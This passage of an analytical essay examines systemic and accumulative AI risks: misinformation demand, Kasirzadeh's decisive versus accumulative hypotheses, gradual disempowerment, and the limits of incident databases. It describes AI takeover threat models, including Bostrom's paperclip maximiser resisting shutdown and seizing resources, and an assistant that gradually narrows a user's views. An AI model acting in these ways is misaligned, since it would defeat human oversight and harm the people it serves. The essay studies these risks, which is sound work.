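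Studies of what people see support the point about demand. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) followed about 16,000 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) combined data on television and internet use and estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. If AI doubled that share and nothing else changed, it would still be only 0.3%.

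After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and again found little sign that AI had changed the results. Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of the argument, although their experiments might seem to support the opposite view. They note that the number of people who see a message varies much more than its persuasiveness does, so in mass persuasion, exposure may matter more than skill.

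This is a strong case against the idea that AI-generated falsehoods will soon convert large numbers of voters. It is less convincing where people do not choose what they see. A campaign that spends $187 million on advertising reaches people who did not seek out its message, and readers of a local newspaper did not ask for a story by an invented journalist. Neither route has yet been shown to affect an election, but demand does not limit them in the same way.

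The argument also hardly applies to workload. A benefits office has to process the letters it receives whether or not anyone wants to read them, and the volunteers at curl had to check every report.

Other work by some of the sceptics suggests why a loss of trust would be serious. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue in *Fighting Misinformation or Fighting for Information?* that increasing trust in reliable sources would do more good than fighting falsehoods, because people see so much more reliable information than misinformation. Suppose that 95 of every 100 stories a person sees are reliable, and that she believes 60% of these and 30% of the false ones. If she stopped believing false stories, she would avoid 1.5 errors per 100 stories. If her belief in reliable stories fell from 60% to 58%, she would reject 1.9 more reliable ones. A small loss of trust in reliable sources could therefore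 do more damage than all the misinformation she believes.

### Whether slow effects can be tested

People who expect gradual erosion often reply, correctly, that short experiments do not measure slow changes in institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies after a single conversation, and an effect of any size would not show what happens to a court over ten years. But they could give the same reply to any disappointing result, so it is weak unless they can say what evidence would prove them wrong.

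Around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Participants saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. This is some evidence against erosion, but three months is short, and everyone around the participants kept their usual feeds. Such an experiment could not detect harm that appears only when most people are affected, such as a general habit of dismissing recordings.

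Researchers could measure that habit by repeating Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's experiments every two years. If realistic fakes are reducing trust in genuine evidence, denials should start to work against video as well as text. If video is still as damaging to politicians in 2030 as it was in the original experiments, despite far more fakes, that would be good evidence against this part of the theory.

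Workload is easier to study, because offices already record how many submissions they receive and how long they take to answer. AI-written submissions will not reach every office at the same time, so researchers could compare offices that receive many with similar offices that still receive few. They would also need a measure of quality, such as the share of decisions that a tribunal overturns on appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating institutions under this kind of pressure before it occurs. Simulations could identify weak points but would depend on assumptions about how officials and citizens respond, so they cannot replace records from real offices.

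The table rates the evidence for each of the four claims and names the most important missing link.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| AI content persuades people | Strong for text conversations with paid volunteers, though most of the effect fades within months | Whether repeated conversations in ordinary life have lasting effects |
| It circulates widely | Strong for the growth of AI advertising in 2026, weak for other content | How many people see AI-generated falsehoods, and how often |
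| It lowers trust in genuine sources | Mixed in experiments; long-running surveys show no faster decline since 2022 | Whether the amount of fake content people normally see is enough to reduce trust |
| It impairs collective decisions | Good for extra work in a few institutions, weak for worse decisions | Records of decision quality before and after AI-written submissions became common |

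## How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

So far, AI-generated content has given some institutions more work and made it harder for them to judge quality, but nobody has shown that it has caused any institution to collapse. Some researchers think that harms of this size could combine into an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Surveys and experiments can't settle a claim about a possible future, so we have to judge this one largely by whether each step in the argument would lead to the next.

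### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one.

Under the decisive hypothesis, "abrupt large-scale events" could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh frames this hypothesis in terms of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Under the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk builds up through "smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which gradually weaken the resilience of society's systems "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

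In the best-known example of a decisive catastrophe, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It stops people from switching it off and takes their resources, because both help it make more paperclips, and humanity dies out as a side effect. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which leaves little room for one that builds up from many causes.

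Kasirzadeh draws three differences between the hypotheses.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Pattern of spread | The system reaches almost everything, so disruption spreads quickly throughout society | Disruption spreads along particular routes, through groups of closely connected systems |
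| Course of the catastrophe | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Disruptions build up, interact and gradually reduce resilience |

She compares the accumulative route to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She traces disturbances through the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. A later financial crisis may then do more damage than it would have before.

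The two hypotheses don't correspond exactly to direct and systemic harm. A superintelligence that seized factories and power stations around the world would do systemic harm very quickly. The accumulative hypothesis differs in that gradual erosion comes first and makes a later shock more dangerous.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

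By 2040, AI assistants help run homes and cities. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

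Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order easily. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh argues that irreversible collapse is a real possibility at that point.

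The final trigger in this scenario is a direct harm, in which attackers break into identifiable power grids and the grids' customers lose electricity. This rapid compromise starts the collapse, and the earlier gradual erosion of institutions leaves society unable to contain it.

The scenario is a weaker illustration of small harms than it first appears. Losing 40% of existing jobs would itself be a disaster for hundreds of millions of people. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, but the scenario's trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, might cause one even in a healthy society. A better test of her hypothesis would use a smaller attack that the world of 2026 would clearly recover from but the world of 2040 would not.

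### A toy model of hidden fragility

A toy model can show how the same shock might be harmless in one decade and fatal in another. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *T* be the public's trust in an institution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose that trust changes over time according to this equation:

d*T*/d*t* = *T*(*T* − *a*)(1 − *T*)

The left side is the rate at which trust changes, and *a* is the threshold, between 0 and 1. If trust is between *a* and 1, the right side is positive and trust grows back towards 1. If trust is below *a*, the factor (*T* − *a*) makes the right side negative and trust falls towards 0.

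Now suppose that trust is complete and a shock, such as a serious scandal, suddenly removes 0.5 of it.

| Threshold *a* | Trust before the shock | Trust just after | Rate of change just after | Result | The institution survives any shock smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.075 | Full recovery | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.025 | Slower recovery | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.025 | Collapse | 0.4 |

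A survey taken before the shock would have found complete trust in all three cases. The cases differ in resilience, which equals 1 − *a* here. Resilience can therefore fall by half, from 0.8 to 0.4, while the visible level of trust stays the same.

The model can represent both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses. In a decisive catastrophe, a single shock is large enough to destroy even a robust institution, such as a shock of 0.9 when *a* is 0.2. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms raise *a* until a more ordinary shock can destroy the institution. If *a* starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a year, the institution can survive a shock of 0.5 during the first six years but not afterwards. Trust stays at 1 until the shock arrives, although slower recovery from small losses might be an early warning.

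The timing of shocks also matters. When *a* is 0.6, a shock of 0.3 leaves trust at 0.7, and it recovers. The institution can survive several such shocks if they are years apart, but two in the same week would reduce trust to 0.4, and it would collapse.

A power grid can become less resilient without its customers noticing. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. If a power company replaced its manual controls with an AI system and dismissed the engineers who could operate the equipment by hand, its customers would still have electricity every day, but the same attack could leave them without power for weeks.

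The model leaves out a great deal, including other institutions and anyone who notices the danger and tries to lower *a*. It also assumes that an institution with no trust can never regain any, so it can't be evidence that real collapses are permanent. Most importantly, it gives no reason to think that AI is raising *a* in any real institution.

### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, a paper from the University of Oxford, develops a similar idea. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact. Bales divides the argument into three claims:

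- **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.
- **Interaction:** Together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would have done alone.
- **Catastrophe:** The combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a cyberattack on a city's hospitals would score 10 on a scale of harm if it happened on its own, and a wave of forged health advice alone would score 5. If the interaction claim is right, the two together would score far more than 15. This might happen if the attack took down the hospitals' websites and left patients with little health advice except the forgeries.

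Gradual erosion can make a rapid compromise worse. After a blackout, officials need people to believe them about which hospitals are open and whether the water is safe. If residents have learned to doubt every official message, more of them will go to a closed hospital or drink unsafe water. An office that is months behind on its letters also has fewer staff to spare for installing software patches.

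Rapid compromises can in turn speed up the erosion of institutions. If hackers disable a government department's website and delay benefit payments, the people affected may reasonably trust the department less. Attackers who steal emails can publish them mixed with forged ones, and the real emails make the forgeries more believable. If the department spends its training budget on repairs, it will also be less prepared for the next attack.

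But attacks can also make institutions stronger. Bales uses the WannaCry attack of 2017, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, to show how expensive these incidents can be. The government responded by spending more to protect the health service's computers. In the toy model, an attack reduces *T* immediately but may raise or lower *a*, depending on what people do next. Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh has measured which effect is usually larger.

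Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to deserve more study. He compares his approach to the way NASA examines how a space mission could fail, without having to prove that it will. He also assumes that in the coming decades no single actor will dominate the world, change will be slow enough for people to respond to it, and no AI agent will have limitless goals like those of the hypothetical paperclip maker. His argument therefore covers a future in which the usual AI takeover stories don't apply.

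This approach can justify research, but it can't provide a probability. Bales sets aside AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence, to examine futures that go badly wrong. He also accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far. His first claim is easy to support, and there are believable examples of the second. The third is much harder to support, because two harms can make each other worse without coming close to an existential catastrophe.

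The catastrophe claim is also weaker than it sounds. It could be true even if an engineered pandemic killed almost everyone by itself and disinformation made little difference. Bales notes that he could have required the interactions to be decisive. He keeps the weaker wording but focuses on cases where the interactions make a catastrophe much worse or more likely.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity might also lose its influence permanently without any final shock. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in *Position* (2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as a form of accumulative risk, but Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in collapse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful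 influence over the future, which can happen while people remain alive and even prosperous.

The argument has five steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI replaces human work and thinking, so institutions need people less.
3. Institutions drift away from what people want, and AI makes them better at pursuing other goals.
4. Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
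5. The loss becomes effectively irreversible.

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions depend on them. For example, a hospital that treats its nurses badly may face a strike. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

AI could replace human work without a sudden leap in its abilities or a rebellion by AI systems. For example, one delivery company might let an AI system set its prices and routes and adjust them every few seconds. A competitor that waits for a human manager to approve each change starts losing customers, which gives its owners a strong reason to copy the first company. Using AI makes business sense for both companies, and neither intends to reduce human influence over the economy.

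Similar changes in other parts of society could add to the pressure. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and the media. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, they may come to see leaving decisions to it as normal, and voters may accept looser rules. Those rules would allow companies to replace more workers, who would then have less money and less bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political result as a bureaucratic state that governs effectively but gives citizens no way to participate democratically.

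### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Critics question the first step in two ways. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but asks when humans were ever in control. The forum post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough for the public to correct their mistakes. If they don't, the rest of the argument needs re-examining.

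Kulveit and colleagues don't need to claim that people ever had full control, since people can lose even limited influence. These objections still affect how much AI could change. An institution that already ignores the public has less responsiveness to lose, but its public also has fewer ways to stop further decline.

Another difficulty for the argument is that institutions often support people whose work they don't need. Rich democracies pay pensions to millions of retired people, who keep their influence because they vote, own property and have legal rights. If those protections last, a person could lose her job to AI without losing her say in how her country is run. A defender of the argument could reply that the governments paying these pensions still need taxes from younger workers. No country has tried to maintain democracy when almost nobody's work was needed, so past experience doesn't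 show which view is right.

It is also unclear who would hold power instead. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, doubts that shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians would all fail to get rich from a booming AI economy, or that AI-generated media would fool everyone about the state of the world. If shareholders keep control of AI companies, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control to AI.

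A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers gradual disempowerment a real problem but not an existential threat by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition requires that humanity permanently lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI is not enough to meet that definition. A country that can still replace or overrule its AI systems hasn't reached that point.

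### Would societies recover?

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that people have recovered from collapses before. After the Western Roman Empire fell, for example, people went on living in its former territories and eventually built new states there. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as today's. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

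COVID-19 is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent. International research produced vaccines within a year, and the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. The connections that spread the disease also helped people share data and equipment. Recovering from a long blackout would be harder because it would disable many of those connections. Even so, Kasirzadeh needs to explain both why the damage would spread everywhere and why recovery would fail everywhere.

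Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each step from AI to an existential outcome. In their illustrative route, a hazardous process has large effects, spreads, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation, and finally prevents people from preserving or rebuilding what is left. Evidence that AI can cause a serious cyberattack supports the early steps but not the last one, especially because people live in many different places and can adapt in different ways.

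Sienicki and Sienicki's route has six transitions from the initial hazard to the existential outcome. A route like this can be believable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. For example, if each transition had an 80% chance of occurring once the previous one had occurred, the chance of completing the route would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% per transition, it would be less than 2%. These numbers are invented, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, and there may be other routes to the same outcome.

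Under the accumulative hypothesis, a partial answer to this is that the same erosion could make several transitions more likely at once. A government that people no longer trust will find it harder to contain an attack and to organise the recovery. An estimate of the risk based on how often each transition happened in healthy societies would then be too low.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because real societies are complicated and a model that accounts for this can help researchers decide what to monitor. The paperclip story is simpler, in her view, because it ignores much of how the world works. She also suggests simulating how the harms interact.

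This is a good reason to study the hypothesis, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a theory can be realistic about complexity without being testable. Kasirzadeh gives no timescale, leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and allows for temporary recoveries. A decade of improving trust could therefore be evidence against her hypothesis or just one of those recoveries.

The toy model has the same problem, because researchers can't find the threshold by surveying trust. A more detailed simulation would need many such thresholds, and nobody has measured them. Researchers would learn more by comparing how well an institution recovers from similar shocks several years apart, such as two outages of the same length.

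Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it is a modest claim. The decisive hypothesis also describes something that has never happened, so the two could be equally plausible and both very unlikely.

### Would competition keep AI in check?

Cowen's main objection to gradual disempowerment is that it would require AI systems to work together against humans, which he sees no reason to expect. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but societies rarely do this except to extreme criminals. Cowen thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much either. He adds that people can already copy the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money, which suggests that many people will own AI. He therefore expects "checks and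 balances forever".

This is a strong objection to the idea that AI systems will jointly seize power. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because competition can produce the outcome they describe without any cooperation. The two delivery companies were rivals throughout. In a real case, competing fleets caught so much cod off Newfoundland that the stock collapsed, although none of them wanted this. Canada closed the main fishery in 1992 and did not officially reopen it to commercial fishing until 2024.

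Bales and Cowen both assume a world with many competing powers, but Bales reaches a more worrying conclusion because they consider different dangers. Competition makes it harder for one company or AI system to take over, but it does little to prevent harms that nobody intends. It still gives customers some protection, because they can leave an AI provider that keeps raising its prices or ignoring complaints, as long as they have money to spend and another provider offers what they want.

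### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats the public as too passive. On this account, their scenarios include feedback that makes the problem grow but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as people noticing what is happening, organising and forcing a change of direction.

Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who includes temporary recoveries and describes society's ability to correct itself as declining rather than absent. But her surveillance example supports it. In that example, citizens' resistance only makes the government watch them more closely, whereas in reality resistance sometimes works.

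Jedlička's historical examples of resistance had mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The direct effect of these protests was often short-lived. Hollywood writers did better in 2023, when they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may find it easier to organise because many of them are highly skilled. Opposition has also extended to elections, with votes against data centres in the American midterms.

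The strike also points to the limits of this reply. It put pressure on studios because they still needed writers. If a studio could make equally popular films without them, a strike would do it little harm. Gradual disempowerment would thus weaken one of the main tools for resisting it. People would have the best chance of success early on, while the harm was still small and easy to ignore. Votes don't depend on employment in the same way, but Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues also assume AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolution.

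Countries are likely to adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička criticises the assumption that AI will spread fairly uniformly and lead to a "global and permanent" loss of influence. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, so it may be better able to absorb sudden job losses. China's government can control both the technology and public discussion of it more tightly. A country that adopts AI slowly could preserve institutions that others lose and later help those countries restore them. But a government that fears falling behind a military rival may decide that moving slowly is too dangerous.

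Resistance to gradual disempowerment could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. A bank run works similarly, because a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. A country could avoid gradual disempowerment through such a conflict but still suffer serious violence.

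## Why systemic harm is said to be harder to detect

People have the best chance of resisting gradual disempowerment while it is still small, but only if they notice it. Many researchers doubt that people will notice slow damage to institutions in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the effects of advanced AI on society as diffuse and difficult to study. The full argument combines points from several authors and has seven premises:

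1. No single event alerts anyone to the harm.
2. Each contribution to the harm is too small to report.
3. Nobody knows what would have happened without AI.
4. The effects appear long after their causes.
5. The usual indicators track an institution's output, which can hold up while its underlying capacity declines.
6. Many of the interactions that cause the harm are private.
7. The harm also weakens the press, science and the courts, which would normally notice it.

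If these premises are true, people will recognise systemic harm later than direct harm and find it harder to identify the cause. However, noticing a harm and explaining it are separate tasks. Traders noticed the 2010 flash crash within minutes, but the explanation was still changing five years later.

The premises also need to be about systemic harm in particular, not just slow harm. The CrowdStrike outage was systemic but obvious, while the intruders at Starwood did direct harm and went undetected for four years.

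### Small contributions and no clear event

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations she accepts and keep offering them, until she finds it hard to consider any others. A reviewer who read only one answer would find nothing wrong. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration, not as a claim about every assistant.

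*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for mild, continuing harms that affect large populations and have no clear beginning or end, such as the gradual erosion of reliable information.

Systemic harm that has no distinct event is hard to detect for anyone who relies on news reports or complaints. But inflation and air pollution have no single event either, and governments track both by measuring them regularly. Fast systemic harms, such as the CrowdStrike outage, do have a distinct event. The lack of an event is therefore a good reason to measure slow harms routinely, but a weak reason to think that systemic harms in general are hidden.

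Systemic harm can also build up from small contributions that nobody would think of reporting. When an office is close to its limit, for example, one more polite letter can add half a day to everyone's wait. The office can still see the total because all the letters arrive in one place, but often no organisation can see the total. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), no single organisation can see every sign of harm, and the companies that build or use an AI system may be unable to detect its diffuse effects. Detection then depends on reports from the people affected, who may not realise that AI played any part.

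### The missing baseline

Suppose a polling company asks 1,000 randomly selected people each year whether they trust the courts, and about half say yes. Some of the change from one year to the next is chance, because each survey reaches different people. At the 95% level, the company can tell two surveys apart only if they differ by at least

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. If trust falls by half a point a year, it takes about nine years to fall that far. Even then, the company has only about an even chance of detecting the fall, because the surveys may happen to understate it. For an 80% chance, trust would have to fall by about 6.3 points, which would take more than 12 years.

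The company could improve its chance of detecting the decline by using the surveys from the years in between or by asking more people. The table shows how long each method would take to reach about an even chance.

| Method | Fall in trust needed (points) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two surveys of 1,000 people | 4.4 | 9 |
| Fit a trend to annual surveys of 1,000 people | 3.5 | 7 |
| Compare two surveys of 10,000 people | 1.4 | 3 |

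None of these methods shows whether AI caused the decline in trust. To find out, the company might compare a region that adopted AI early with one that adopted it late. This comparison needs four surveys instead of two, so it has more random error. With 1,000 people in each survey, trust would have to fall by 6.2 points more in the early region for the difference to stand out from that error. If the gap grew by half a point a year, that would take about 12 years, and by then AI would probably be common in both regions.

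Americans' trust in the news media has recently fallen by about two points a year, a decline that annual surveys can detect within a few years. But these surveys can't establish how much of the fall is due to AI, since trust was already falling before generative AI existed.

The same difficulty arises with individuals. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, the person may be using it because they are lonely, or both. Direct harm usually has a much clearer baseline, as when a clinic's patient records disappear overnight and its staff know the records were there the day before.

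Of the seven premises, this one gives the best reason to expect more trouble with systemic harm, because many interacting causes are hard to separate even when the harm happens quickly. But it mainly concerns explaining the harm rather than detecting it, since people can notice that something is wrong without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

### Delays and misleading indicators

*AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026) argues that AI can weaken an institution by helping it. In a British government trial, 20,000 civil servants reported that an AI assistant saved them about 26 minutes a day. Šucha expects savings like these to create pressure to cut staff, starting with junior staff, whose work AI can most easily match. But junior jobs are where people learn the judgement they will need as senior officials.

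The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a ministry needs ten years to turn a recruit into an expert and stops recruiting in 2026. People hired earlier would continue to become experts until 2036, so the shortage would start a decade after the decision that caused it.

However, the premise about delays applies to any slow harm, whether direct or systemic. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after a worker breathes it in, and that is a direct harm to an identifiable person.

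Meanwhile, the ministry might look healthy. It would produce as many briefings as before and answer letters as quickly, because AI is good at keeping up output. Šucha worries that the ministry would eventually be unable to do this without AI and have too few people left who could recognise a wrong answer.

His essay describes how this could happen but doesn't measure lost judgement in any ministry. There is some evidence of a similar effect in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads may explain part of the fall.

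This result supports the premise that people can lose a skill while AI helps them do their work. The researchers found the decline by looking at work done without AI, which also suggests a remedy. Šucha recommends that institutions regularly test what their staff can do unaided and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. Airlines already have pilots fly by hand to preserve the skill.

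Poor indicators can also hide weak protection against direct harm. A company that counts its backups but never tries to restore one may discover only after an attack that they don't work.

### Private conversations and weakened institutions

Conversations with AI assistants are usually private, but the companies that run the assistants often have records of them. Researchers at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. Gomez and colleagues report that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, but that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

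Systemic harm is hidden mainly from the public. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers can see most early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. They also describe the companies' current disclosures as occasional snapshots, which outsiders can't use to follow a trend. An intrusion into a company's network is also largely hidden from the public, and the company may prefer not to disclose it.

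Social media is another source of information. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of public posts about AI. The software detected surges of posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions, after particular product releases and other events. Tracking posts can reveal a problem sooner than a database that depends on news reports, but it relies on people knowing that something has gone wrong, and someone whose views have gradually narrowed is unlikely to post about it.

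The last premise is that if AI overwhelms the institutions that normally investigate harm, such as newspapers, scientific journals and courts, they may fail to notice other harms, including the damage to themselves. Research suggests that losing an investigator has consequences. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. One plausible reason is that lenders expected worse management without the newspaper's scrutiny.

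AI did not cause those closures, and the institutions it has burdened have often noticed the problem themselves. Judges caught the invented citations in Charlotin's database, and curl's volunteers complained about worthless reports long before Stenberg ended the payments. These examples are biased towards problems that were detected, because nobody can list the cases that everyone missed. Still, for a systemic harm to go completely unnoticed, the press, researchers, courts and affected staff would all have to fail at about the same time. An intruder can hide a direct harm much more easily by deleting a company's logs.

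### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, which capture sudden harms better than slow ones. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor with a broader definition, which covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218.

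A gradual loss of trust could fit the OECD's definition as a "circumstance" or a "series of events". But the monitor processes news articles in four-day windows, so it may record articles about the same incident as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. This makes it poorly suited to tracking a decline that lasts ten years.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Small disadvantages at each step can compound. If a dramatic accident had a 90% chance of passing each step and a slow harm had a 50% chance, about 53% of such accidents would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% of the slow harms.

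Two studies of these databases found very few reports of lost trust. In one, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents. Only four involved a loss of trust in institutions and six an erosion of trust in public information, while 108 involved impersonation or identity theft. They warn that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in the databases they used.

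In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and classified none as an erosion of trust in public information. They consider slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, "likely under-counted", though the incidents did include some, among them 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use.

These low counts are a poor measure of how much trust AI has destroyed. They come from incidents involving children, where a loss of trust is unlikely to show up, and Jiao and colleagues gave each incident at most one code for harm to individuals and one for harm to society. Their statement about under-counting is an inference from how reporting works, since there is no complete count to compare with. Li, Jiang and Liu rightly say that a harm may exist even if it is difficult to measure, but the difficulty is not evidence for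 it.

A rising number of reports can also be misleading, because it may only mean that more people are using AI. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then used company data and surveys to estimate what had happened in all such conversations.

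| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, total harm grew even as harm per conversation fell. The figures are rough because they use data about ChatGPT for every other chatbot, but they illustrate why a database needs information about use as well as harm.

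### Adding incidents together

Laws that require companies to report incidents share some of the databases' limits. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and it requires reports only of serious ones, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, sets high thresholds, such as more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues note that it refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding several together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find that existing rules focus mainly on harm to individuals and on particular uses of AI, and offer few tools for assessing combined effects on institutions.

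Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that have a common cause. Two of the cases depended on it:

- **Grok images:** At the peak, users of Grok created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might score two or three out of five for severity, but the researchers put the whole set at four or five.
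- **Chatbots and mental health:** About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of a mental health crisis. No single conversation was serious enough to qualify, but the pattern was.

Both cases met the criteria for an international response once the researchers grouped the incidents. Their scoring is not entirely consistent, since they also say that neither case reached level four in any single category of harm. The Grok case is better evidence about large numbers of direct harms than about systemic harm, because each image had an identifiable victim.

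The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial companies to group related computer failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) treats smaller incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Companies must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

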